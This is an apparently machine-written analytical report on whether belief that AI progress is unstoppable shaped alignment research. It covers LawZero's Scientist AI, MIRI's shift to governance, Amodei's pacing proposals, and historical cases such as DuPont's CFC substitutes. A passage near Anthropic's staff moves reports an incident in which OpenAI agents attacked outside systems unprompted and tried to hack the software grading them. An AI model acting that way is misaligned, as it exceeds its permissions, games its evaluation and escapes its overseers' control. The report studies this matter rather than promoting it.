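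The theorem is sound, but the argument depends on two numbers that nobody can compute in practice. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that tests could refute the claim that R is small but couldn't establish it. They have requirements for the software that sorts facts from claims, but no finished method. Their guarantee doesn't cover misuse, honest errors or the safety of any agent built around the Predictor.

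That last gap matters commercially because customers want agents. Bengio told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in April 2026 that the same mathematics could produce a safe agent. The Predictor would estimate which actions are likely to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and developers would use those estimates to train an agent. The theory paper that followed in July leaves the safety of such agents to future work, so the published guarantee covers only the non-agent version, which is in less demand.

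*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that a system must act to learn what causes what, so LawZero will always trail companies whose AI can experiment. A commenter replies that a system can learn a lot about causes from simple assumptions, such as that causes come before effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The Predictor could also learn from experiments people have already run. It would probably still be slower at discovering something new, because choosing the next experiment is much of what scientists do. The post also points out that an honest answer to "How can cancer be cured?" might include building an agent. The guardrail is supposed to catch such an answer, but it can do so only if the Predictor detects the danger.

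LawZero started in June 2025 with US$30 million, and by August it had more than US$35 million, according to Hemmadi (2025), in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*. In September 2026 Canada and Germany added a far larger commitment, which LawZero (2026) describes as up to 300 million Canadian dollars. It will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing power in Canada. Ten of the 16 people who wrote the theory paper work at LawZero, already the top of the range that Arb Research had estimated for everyone working on Scientist AI. (Four of the others work at Arb Research, so its reviews of the field aren't entirely independent of this project.)

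The output so far is mainly theory. LawZero lists conceptual papers and one experimental study, which tested ordinary language models rather than a Predictor and found that they can detect when researchers disturb their internal activity. Bengio and colleagues still list testing their main assumptions as future work, and nobody has published a comparison between a trained Predictor and a language model of similar size.

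### A fixed path or a hard problem

This field may be small because funders assumed frontier systems would win no matter what anyone did. To support that explanation, a critic has to show that funders held this belief, gave it as the reason for their choices, and chose differently when they believed something else. ARIA's change of course is the best evidence so far because its leaders did all three.

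But the £18 million decision rested on a forecast that Dalrymple had revised after seeing measurements of new models. The money also stayed within the programme, and the cancelled team was going to adapt frontier AI rather than build a rival to it. The gatekeeper decision fits the critics' account better. ARIA stopped pursuing an agreement because one looked unlikely, and if everyone who might push for an agreement reasons that way, it becomes even less likely. One British programme probably had little influence on the outcome, so ARIA may simply have been realistic.

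The other explanation is that the proposals looked too hard or too uncompetitive. Open Philanthropy gave similar reasons, which weren't unreasonable, when it set a high bar for its three least conventional research areas in 2025. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) observes that most attempts at safety by design either avoid neural networks or differ greatly from the standard way of training leading models. Funders also had little to assess with Scientist AI. When Wiblin asked why companies weren't investing in a design that might be both safer and more capable, Bengio said that they didn't really understand it, and added "to their credit" that he hadn't yet published the mathematics.

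Bengio's other answer was about competition. From conversations inside the leading companies, he thinks they have the means to try a different recipe but put all their attention into small improvements to the current one because they fear falling behind. An executive who believes a rival will get ahead next quarter has enough reason to do this, even without believing that AI progress is unstoppable.

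LawZero's government funding fits neither explanation well. Canada and Germany evidently didn't think the path was fixed, or didn't mind if it was, and they didn't wait for proof that the design works. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) shows that ministers were already discussing cooperation with LawZero in February, five months before the theory paper. Their alliance aims to reduce dependence on foreign technology, and a design that American companies aren't already selling suits that aim well. Private donors had other motives, and not all of them were committed to the frontier path either. Coefficient Giving, for example, is among the supporters that Bengio and colleagues thank.

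On balance, difficulty and competition explain more of the field's small size than a belief that nobody can change the path of AI progress. LawZero could help separate the two explanations by training a Predictor and a language model of the same size on the same sources, then comparing their accuracy on questions whose answers neither has seen. If the Predictor did as well, funders who still stayed away could no longer say that it was uncompetitive.

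### What the alternatives need from frontier systems

Defenders of frontier-focused research can reply that much of their work would be useful on another path too. Evidence from both programmes supports this reply. Bengio describes Scientist AI as a change to the training objective and the form of the data, which would keep most of the techniques behind today's models. LawZero's first product would be a guardrail around other companies' agents. Bengio and colleagues also concede that a Predictor's internal numbers might contain a hidden goal-seeking process even when its explanations are coherent. Finding such a process is a job for interpretability researchers, who have learned their methods on language models.

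ARIA depends on frontier models even more directly, since it wants fleets of AI agents to write the proofs. A checker makes it safe to use a proof from an untrusted agent, but there is no such checker for the claim that a world model matches the world. If an agent helps write the world model, people have to trust the agent or check its work themselves. Ammann therefore lists whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030 as an open question. The success of this alternative could depend on alignment research focused on frontier models.

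Dalrymple hopes that frontier companies will in turn train their models on ARIA's tools, since a proof checker gives feedback that a model can't easily cheat. That would make the tools more valuable, but it would also make frontier models better at reasoning. Under differential technological development, whether this is a good trade depends on whether it speeds up the tools or the models more. Dalrymple calls it a "win-win" but doesn't estimate which would speed up more.

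Some frontier-focused work would still be useless if a different kind of AI were built, as in the worked example. Training a model on people's approval, the largest category in Delaney and colleagues' count, couldn't be used in Scientist AI, whose rules forbid that kind of reward. Interpretability and proof tools are better choices for a funder who doesn't know which kind of AI will be built.

Money is the harder constraint. Wiblin reports that a frontier-scale Scientist AI would cost billions, many times what Canada and Germany have promised. Bengio admits that Scientist AI may not come fast enough but thinks it is worth trying, given the stakes. Both programmes could use more time. A pause in training new frontier models would provide it, and researchers could still use existing models, which can already write proofs and help sort data.

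## What changed in research when beliefs about slowing AI changed

Since 2023, several influential people have come to think that companies and governments could at least slow AI down. If belief in inevitability steers alignment research, some research should have changed when they changed their minds. The most informative cases are those where someone explained their change of mind and then moved staff or funding.

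### The pause that nobody took

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories wanted every developer to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if companies refused. More than 30,000 people had signed within a year, according to *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024).

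People who signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause presumably did not think AI was unstoppable, but the research they asked for was conventional. They wanted companies and independent experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. In a passage that Coyne (2023) quotes in *Using AI to cheat*, they also asked developers to refocus on making "today's powerful, state-of-the-art systems" more accurate, interpretable, robust and aligned. Critics blame this kind of frontier-focused alignment research on belief in inevitability, yet people who publicly rejected that belief called for more of it.

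No company paused, so we never learned what researchers would have done with the extra time. Six months after the letter, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that development was still advancing rapidly, though the letter had helped make it normal to voice deep fears about AI. Delaney and colleagues' 80 company papers date from January 2022 to July 2024, so somebody could compare their topics before and after the letter. But OpenAI released ChatGPT four months before the letter and GPT-4 in the same month as it, and either could have changed what researchers studied.

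*Pause Giant AI Experiments* did expose a gap in research on how to restrain AI development. The letter contained no detailed plan for enforcing a moratorium. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (November 2023) noted that few people had tried to draft concrete international proposals, and it offered a draft treaty.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now wants to slow AI but still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) questions what anyone would have done with the extra time, because the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of much deception. He writes that using them to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

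Amodei's objection largely assumes that alignment research means research on frontier systems, and for that kind of research it is a good argument. A six-month pause in 2023 might have delayed every later model by six months, but it would not have given anyone longer to work with the models of 2026 before more dangerous ones arrived. Researchers who experiment on capable models should want the extra time late. But laws, chip monitoring, proof software and theories of agency also take years to develop, and people working on them could have used the time in 2023 just as well.

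### MIRI loses hope in one plan and gains some in another

For most of its history, MIRI worked on how to build AI far smarter than people without causing a catastrophe. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication first. MIRI thought the field was very unlikely to solve alignment quickly enough to prevent human extinction, so it wanted governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI.

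MIRI had lost hope in a technical solution and gained a little hope in governments. In 2023 politicians and the public took the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. At a US Senate forum that MIRI's chief executive attended, the majority leader opened by asking everyone for their probability of doom.

MIRI also said that enforcing an international agreement had seemed so obviously difficult that, until recently, it had placed much more hope in alignment research, even though the field had made little progress. This is some of the best evidence for the critics, because MIRI gave its belief that a halt was close to hopeless as a reason for its priorities, and it changed those priorities after it became less pessimistic.

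The order of events weakens this evidence. MIRI (2024) says it began cutting alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, when its leaders judged that a research push begun in 2017 had largely failed. It turned to policy only in 2023. MIRI therefore did less alignment research because it was disappointed with its own results, and it moved to policy work because it had new hope in governments. A commenter defending the change wrote that they would be much less enthusiastic about government intervention if they expected a technical solution in time.

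The earlier belief that nobody would stop AI gave MIRI's researchers a reason to work on alignment, but it didn't lead them to study frontier systems. They chose an approach far from what AI companies were doing, and much of their work was theory, such as agent foundations.

Not everyone agreed with the new strategy. Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, thought research was MIRI's greater strength and wanted more technical work that could support safety standards. Another commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, too few to conclude that the problem was hopeless, and worried that newcomers were choosing either policy or existing research agendas. Two of MIRI's leaders, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, instead thought humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence, and should first use a long halt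 in AI development to find ways to make people smarter.

MIRI changed what it spent money on as well as its message. Its total spending stayed about the same, at between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024 and about $7.1 million in 2025. But for 2026, MIRI (2025) planned to spend about $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research, mostly into governance, with the rest going to operations. It still supported "a small amount" of technical alignment research. Donors were cautious at first, and its fundraiser brought in just over $1.8 million against a $6 million target, though it earned all the available matching money.

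### How governments could check a halt

MIRI's remaining research is mostly technical governance, which asks how governments could limit AI and check that others are keeping to the limits. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted an agreement that the United States and China would lead. It limits training by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP:

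- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is prohibited.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers need approval and inspectors monitor the training.
- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone can train without approval or monitoring.

The Chinese company DeepSeek used roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its R1 model, so the agreement would have prohibited that training run. Existing models would stay in use.

To enforce these limits, governments would have to find the chips. This is more practical than it sounds because frontier training needs thousands of specialized chips from a concentrated supply chain. Governments would combine sales records, power consumption data, intelligence gathering, inspections and whistleblower reports. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, 16 of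 these chips would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations and about a week to perform 10²².

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that, as training methods improve, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls to about a third each year. If research continued at that rate, the number would fall by a factor of 100, the gap between the two thresholds, in a little over four years. A training run small enough to escape all monitoring would then match one at today's prohibited level, and someone with 16 chips could finish it in a week.

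Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict some research too, though they dislike the idea. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, so governments could check compliance partly by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers.

This part of the agreement would be awkward for people who want a halt to let alternatives catch up. Inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs used only existing, approved methods, and governments could extend the research limits to any other kind of AI that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. LawZero might need permission to train a Predictor of useful size. AI for a single application, such as driving a car, would be explicitly exempt, so a halt would suit Drexler's limited services much better than it would suit a new design for general intelligence.

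Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist, and that new methods or more capable AI could make it ineffective. If the United States paused alone, it might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They propose starting with confidence-building and transparency. But they have at least replaced the claim that nobody could enforce a halt with narrower questions that researchers can study, such as whether an inspector can examine a chip and tell what it is computing.

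MIRI's governance team has continued this work, and by mid-2026 it had six new papers to present at a machine learning workshop, according to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026). None of it is alignment research in the usual sense, so anyone counting alignment papers would see MIRI's change of strategy mainly as a decline.

### Company leaders ask for a slower pace

In a January 2026 essay, Amodei still argued that stopping or even substantially slowing AI was untenable, because the recipe for building it was simple and authoritarian countries would carry on. By June, Anthropic wanted the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. But in July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier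 promises to pause.

Amodei changed his position much more clearly in his September essay, writing that companies "must slow the pace" of capability gains. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on limits with their governments' support, and that democracies then seek agreements with authoritarian states. OpenAI's Sam Altman called the evaluators a great idea and said OpenAI would have them too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also supported Amodei's call. But competition, profit and opposition from President Trump were obstacles to a coordinated slowdown.

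In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great, and he thinks people can build it safely. Only the first has much to do with feasibility. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible.

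These proposals raise research questions that hardly matter to someone who thinks the pace is fixed:

- Waiting periods: Amodei suggests that for 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model, companies shouldn't use it to improve future models. Somebody has to define "significantly more capable" so that a company can't avoid the wait by releasing many small improvements.
- Limits on computing power for AI research: an inspector would have to distinguish research from ordinary use. That is harder now that AI agents do research, since an agent designing an experiment may look much like one answering a customer.
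- Embedded evaluators: they need enough access to judge how a company trains its models, and enough independence to report what the company would prefer to hide.

### How much time the proposals would gain

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has tried to estimate how much delay these measures would cause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports these medians:

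| Measure | What it delays | Median delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| Wait of 14 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |

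The ranges around these medians are wide. Lifland generously assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, and that the shorter one lasts throughout the rapid automation of AI research. Anthropic has adopted the last two measures, the 14-day wait as an experiment and the six-week delay for its next generation of models. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a company can lose a good deal of its lead by postponing a training run while its researchers keep improving their methods and reach dangerous capabilities almost as soon. Lifland thinks the model somewhat underestimates this delay.

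Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two, if used well, could greatly reduce the risk. If Lifland's model is roughly right, even the 60- to 90-day wait would add only a few months. The rest would have to come from Amodei's other proposals, such as letting the government block models that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports that power but expects bitter disputes over its use because the science of risk assessment is so weak. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research.

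The AI Futures Project also argues for the pause that Amodei rejects. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, so the United States needs an international deal. He suggests the MIRI team's draft as one of two models for it. He thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China still seemed determined to race, he thinks the United States should resume research, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.

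This plan answers the objection that China would continue by making the pause conditional on China's response, but it depends on American leaders recognizing a failed negotiation before they lose the lead. The disagreement about time also affects research. If one or two years are enough, researchers should spend them experimenting on current models, as Amodei suggests. A decade would leave time for theory and new designs.

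### Whether Anthropic is asking for what suits it

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing manifestos by technology executives, thinks Amodei is sincere but doesn't trust the plan. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that all the September proposals benefit Anthropic, which was leading the AI race and preparing to go public. He thinks Amodei wants the government to require the testing Anthropic already does, and wasn't worried enough to delay the company's share sale. Karpf agrees that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, but he wants regulators, not the industry, to decide how to control it.

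Karpf's criticism of embedded evaluators is particularly good. Supervisors work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose large fines, but evaluators whom a company invites in have no such power. They might also earn a fifth of what the company's own staff earn, which would tempt them to apply for a job there. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron.

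Amodei partly answers this in the November essay. He now wants a law that makes evaluators mandatory, lets the government block even internal models and leaves states free to go further. The waiting period is also hard for Karpf to explain, since it would most hurt the company with the best model, which Karpf thinks is Anthropic. But Anthropic has already taken steps toward many of the rules Amodei proposes, and a law could impose them on rivals that haven't.

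Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, has a different objection. Anthropic hopes rivals will copy its safety practices, but by competing at the frontier it also encourages them to race toward superintelligence. If those practices are still badly inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, the benefit of spreading them doesn't justify encouraging the race.

### Who actually moved

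Anthropic has moved staff as well as making statements. Constantin (2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*) reports that dozens of its engineers and other technical employees had switched from improving capabilities to working on alignment, security or safeguards, and that more than 100 others were following, including several senior leaders of capabilities work. For comparison, one count, using a narrow definition, put the whole field of technical AI safety at about 600 people in 2025.

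The figures don't show how many of the new people went to alignment rather than to security, which keeps thieves from copying a model, or safeguards, which builds classifiers that detect misuse. Amodei said the training delay was meant to protect the next model and improve its alignment. None of this involves an alternative development path.

Two other causes could explain the same moves, and Amodei gives both as reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second is the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the software that graded them. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), agents had started breaking loose inside OpenAI in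 May and were hacking other companies by July, but the public didn't learn how serious it was until August.

A company that had just watched this happen would probably move engineers to security and alignment even if it thought the pace of AI was fixed. The same events seem to have changed Amodei's mind about pacing and made safety work more urgent, so the timing of the staff moves doesn't show how much each change contributed to them.

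The choice of projects might show whether beliefs about slowing AI changed research. The incident gives researchers a reason to study swarms of agents, monitoring and containment, whatever they believe about the pace of AI. Someone who also expects an extra year or two has a reason to start work that won't produce results for that long. Anthropic could ask each person who moved how long their new project will take and whether they would have chosen it without a slowdown. Researchers could then compare the answers with those from companies that saw the same incident but opposed slowing down. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported disagreement over a coordinated slowdown within days of Amodei's September essay, so such companies should exist.

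## Earlier technologies said to be unstoppable, and the safety research they received

Anthropic's leaders came to favor slowing AI just as an alarming incident gave them other reasons to move staff, so it is hard to know how much the change of belief mattered. Some older technologies have a longer and clearer record. The best example is a chemical company whose spending on a safer product fell when it stopped expecting limits on its existing one and rose when it expected them again.

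### DuPont and the substitutes for CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and made insulating foam. They don't burn and are barely toxic, which made them hard to replace. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet light. Chlorine is a catalyst, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules.

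DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, promised to stop making them if credible evidence showed that they threatened health. Meanwhile, it argued that the evidence was too weak to justify regulation, and it began looking for substitutes. Smith (1998), who analyzed the ethics of DuPont's strategy, and Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, give figures for that search.

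| Period | Prospects for limits on CFCs | DuPont's work on substitutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late 1970s | The US bans most CFC aerosols in 1978 | $3–4 million a year (Smith) or $70 million in five years (Falkner) |
| 1980 | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposes wider limits | DuPont publishes its findings |
| Early 1980s | The Reagan administration has little interest in wider limits | No spending |
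| 1985–86 | Scientists report the Antarctic ozone hole, and DuPont staff expect strict rules | About $5 million, and the programme resumes |
| 1988 | Governments have signed the Montreal Protocol, which halves production | More than $30 million |
| 1989 | Pressure grows for a complete phase-out | More than $45 million |

Falkner's and Smith's figures for the 1970s don't agree. Smith's comes to $15–20 million over five years, and adding the $1 million a year that Smith lists separately for atmospheric research would close little of the gap. Prices roughly doubled between the late 1970s and 1989, but DuPont's spending rose faster by either figure. In real terms, it spent about 60% more in 1989 than in a typical late-1970s year by Falkner's figure, and five to seven times as much by Smith's.

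The research probably ended a little later than some accounts suggest when they date its end to about 1980. Limits looked fairly likely that year because the EPA wanted to extend its rules beyond aerosols. They began to look unlikely after Ronald Reagan took office in January 1981, and *Du Pont*, a campaign group's case study, dates the halt to that point.

The 1981 halt had other possible causes besides politics. The industry already had some encouraging data. In October 1981 the Chemical Manufacturers Association's *The Chlorofluorocarbon Ozone Theory* (1981) reported slight increases in measured total ozone. The substitutes were also disappointing. DuPont's chemists had identified several by the late 1970s, but Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, write that all of them were too toxic or too expensive to compete with CFCs. The National Academy of Sciences also cut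 its estimate of eventual ozone loss from more than 10% to 2–4%, as Maxwell and Briscoe point out, but its reports appeared in 1982 and 1983, too late to explain the halt.

The restart in 1986 is easier to explain. That June, two DuPont scientists, one of them Joe Steed, calculated that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss. Steed and the head of the industry's lobbying group also believed that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first. So a belief in inevitability did steer safety research at DuPont, but the belief was about regulation rather than the technology.

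DuPont's own words suggest that the new science alone did not persuade it. In a position statement that September, the company still saw no immediate hazard at current emission levels and expected the main scientific questions to take many more years to resolve. It also wrote that neither the market nor regulatory policy had given anyone a reason to commercialize the substitutes, and that with the right incentives they could be available in volume in about five years. According to Smith, research spending in the CFC business reached DuPont's company-wide average only in 1988, after the Protocol had secured a market.

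DuPont expected CFC substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the common CFCs, so hardly anyone would buy them while CFCs were legal. Suppose a company has to invest $500 million, about what DuPont had spent by 1993, and would earn $1 billion (an invented figure) if governments banned CFCs and nothing if they didn't. The investment makes sense only if the chance of a ban is above 50%. An executive who put the chance at 20% could worry about the ozone layer and still be unable to justify the investment.

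Estimates of what was technically possible also changed. Smith notes that while DuPont opposed limits, it said there were no effective substitutes, but once it supported the Protocol, it said it could develop them. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that in March 1988 company officials thought alternatives for refrigeration, the main use, were at least five years away. The newspaper's *Du Pont Taking Steps to Protect Endangered Ozone* reported that six months later DuPont promised commercial production by 1990 of a refrigerant the industry had long considered. Starting to make one chemical does not replace CFCs everywhere, but a company's claim that a safer design is infeasible is weak evidence when the company has no reason to try hard to develop one.

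DuPont mostly looked for chemicals that closely resembled CFCs, so that customers could keep similar equipment. Some of these still damaged ozone, and Congress voted in 1990 to eventually ban the most widely used one. Others were strong greenhouse gases, which governments agreed in 2016 to phase down. Electronics companies, which had used CFCs to clean circuit boards, switched to water-based cleaning or redesigned the process so the boards needed no cleaning. One environmental manager told Maxwell and Briscoe that "the writing was on the wall" and that it was better to move at the company's own pace. The expectation of a ban thus produced both improved versions of CFCs and ways to do without them, and it was customers with no CFC business to protect who found ways to do without them.

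DuPont comes closer than any of the AI cases to passing the three tests for whether a belief shaped research. Its staff held the belief, it gave the lack of incentives as a reason for leaving the substitutes undeveloped, and it behaved differently when the outlook changed. But the belief influenced research by affecting the sales DuPont expected. Critics of AI inevitability who hope to change company research might therefore achieve more through a credible bill than by writing persuasive essays.

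### Bacteria too weak to escape

Molecular biologists did safety research in the 1970s because they had stopped some of their own experiments and wanted to resume them. These recombinant DNA experiments joined genes from different organisms, usually so that bacteria could copy them. The standard bacterium was *E. coli*. Some strains of it live in the human gut, and biologists worried that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer virus might infect people.

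In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiments until someone had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the resulting DNA molecules from spreading. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

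About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California in February 1975 and agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume, with precautions to match the risk. Some precautions were physical, such as sealed cabinets. The biologist Sydney Brenner promoted a more original one, which was to use bacteria that could not live outside the laboratory.

Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama who had wanted an even wider pause, led the best-known attempt to make such bacteria. His strain, χ1776, could not make an essential part of its cell wall or one of the building blocks of DNA, so researchers had to supply both. Bile also killed it, so it was unlikely to survive in the gut. The work took longer than the biologists had hoped. An early version survived without the cell-wall ingredient by producing a protective slime, and Curtiss's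 team had to remove that ability too.

In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of this research, required that in some of the riskier experiments no more than one bacterium in 100 million be able to preserve the foreign DNA outside laboratory conditions. A liter of dense culture can hold about 10¹² bacteria, so even a strain that met the standard might leave 10,000 survivors if the whole liter spilled. Laboratories therefore used weakened bacteria together with physical barriers.

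The pause was effective at stimulating safety research because it came with a condition for ending it. People who wanted to do the forbidden experiments could resume them sooner by helping to make them safe. By contrast, a company could have waited out the six-month AI pause proposed in the 2023 open letter without making anything safer.

Asilomar complicates the arguments of both sides in the AI dispute. The biologists expected the technique to spread and mostly wanted it to, yet they held back and invented a new kind of safety measure. So people can believe a technology will arrive eventually and still control when it does. But their safety research was the kind that critics of frontier-focused alignment research complain about, because they made the chosen technique safer without considering whether anyone should use it. The organizers deliberately left biological weapons and the ethics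 of altering genes off the agenda.

The case also has limits as a model. Only a small community could do the experiments in 1974, NIH could withhold grants, and hardly anyone had money at stake, since Genentech, the first well-known company in the field, was not founded until 1976. The dangers also turned out to be much smaller than many had feared. Researchers found χ1776 slow and troublesome to grow, and NIH relaxed most of its rules after tests in the late 1970s suggested that ordinary laboratory *E. coli* was already very unlikely to cause an epidemic. A mistaken pause of seven months did biology little harm, partly because no rival was ready to take advantage of it.

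### Nuclear power and two wrong expectations

Light-water reactors use ordinary water to carry away heat and to slow the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction. They now dominate nuclear power, but Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* notes that in the industry's first years, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to become the dominant type.

Robin Cowan's 1990 article in *The Journal of Economic History* is the standard explanation of how light water reactors became dominant. The US Navy developed them because it wanted a compact reactor for submarines. When the government wanted a civilian power station quickly, only the naval design was ready. American subsidies then helped light water spread to Europe, and in the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse lost a great deal of money selling reactors at fixed prices. Utilities ordered dozens more. Engineers learned from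 each one, and by the time the alternatives were ready for the market, light water was too far ahead. This is the kind of path dependence Brian Arthur described.

Light-water reactors did not get all the safety research they needed, even after they beat competing designs. A reactor that normally produces 3,000 megawatts of heat still produces roughly 200 just after it shuts down. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core before the fuel melts. Reactors grew in size so quickly in the 1960s that engineers could no longer assume the containment building would hold a melted core, so they depended heavily on emergency cooling to prevent a meltdown.

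In tests on a small model of a reactor at an Idaho laboratory in 1970 and 1971, much of the emergency cooling water escaped through the broken pipe without reaching the core. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, issued interim rules and then held public hearings from early 1972 into 1973. Scientists from the commission's own laboratories testified that they doubted the calculations behind the rules, and the final rules were somewhat stricter. In December 1978 engineers finally cut off the cooling water to a small working reactor built for such tests, and its fuel stayed cooler than computer models had predicted.

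The research was late partly because AEC leaders expected uranium to run short and breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they use, to replace light water reactors. Milton Shaw, who ran reactor development at the AEC, treated light water as a mature technology whose remaining problems industry could solve, and put the breeder first. Congress stopped funding the main American breeder project in 1983, before anyone had built it. So a confident forecast about the next technology drew money away from making the current one safe. Defenders of frontier-focused alignment research could reasonably cite this as a warning against neglecting the systems that companies are building.

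The same priority hurt a design that might have been safer. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory and had helped invent the light-water reactor, favored a reactor whose fuel was dissolved in molten salt. This design didn't need high-pressure water, and in an emergency a plug of frozen salt would melt and let the fuel drain into tanks where the chain reaction could not continue. A small experimental version ran at Oak Ridge from 1965 to 1969. The AEC ended the program in 1973 but briefly revived it, and the agency that took over the AEC's research closed it for good in 1976. Weinberg also lost his post in 1973. In his memoir he recalled a powerful congressman telling him that if he was worried about reactor safety, it might be time for him to leave nuclear energy.

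H. G. MacPherson, who had led the molten-salt work, later blamed the programme's end on thin political support and competition from the breeder programme. He said the support was thin because hardly anyone outside Oak Ridge understood the technology, while the breeder programme had started earlier and spread contracts across the country. The AEC also had technical objections, because the salt corroded and cracked the metal and the reactor produced radioactive tritium that was hard to contain. If a belief in inevitability ended the programme, the best candidate is faith in the breeder, but officials without that faith might still have closed it for its technical problems.

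Some writers go further and argue that lock-in kept better reactors out. *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018), a blog post, claims that light water reactors blocked designs that were both safer and cheaper. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* argues that dependence on light water kept engineers from developing a safer reactor even after severe accidents. That may be true of molten salt reactors, but nobody has run a full-size commercial one, so the design's advantages are mostly unproven. The blog post links to a critical assessment of it. Alternatives that did get substantial funding had a mixed record. Britain ordered its first full-size advanced gas-cooled station, Dungeness B, in 1965, and it produced no electricity until 1983.

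Engineers also kept comparing alternatives on paper. In the 1980s the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reviewed improvements to light-water reactors and other reactor concepts that might be safer. The National Academies' *Nuclear Power* (1992) evaluated advanced designs from invited companies on criteria such as safety and cost, but could not meaningfully compare their safety in numerical terms. Two decades after the AEC first closed the molten-salt programme, experts still couldn't say how much safety, if any, the world had given up.

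### How often people hold back

Three cases can show how expectations affect safety research, but not how often people manage to restrain a technology. *Paths Untaken* (2022), a Verfassungsblog essay by Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who studies AI governance, covers many more. It describes technologies that governments and companies delayed, abandoned or never built, even though many people at the time thought them inevitable. Most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered came to nothing. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological "death dust". Nobody built the bomb planned by the physicist Edward Teller, which would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

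Maas has also compiled a longer list of about 160 candidates, many of which need more analysis. He thinks history books make restraint look rarer than it is. Dropped proposals are less memorable than dangerous new weapons, and they end up in footnotes if anyone recorded them at all. Historians may also assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked, when officials had rejected it because of a treaty, a rivalry between departments or fear of the risks.

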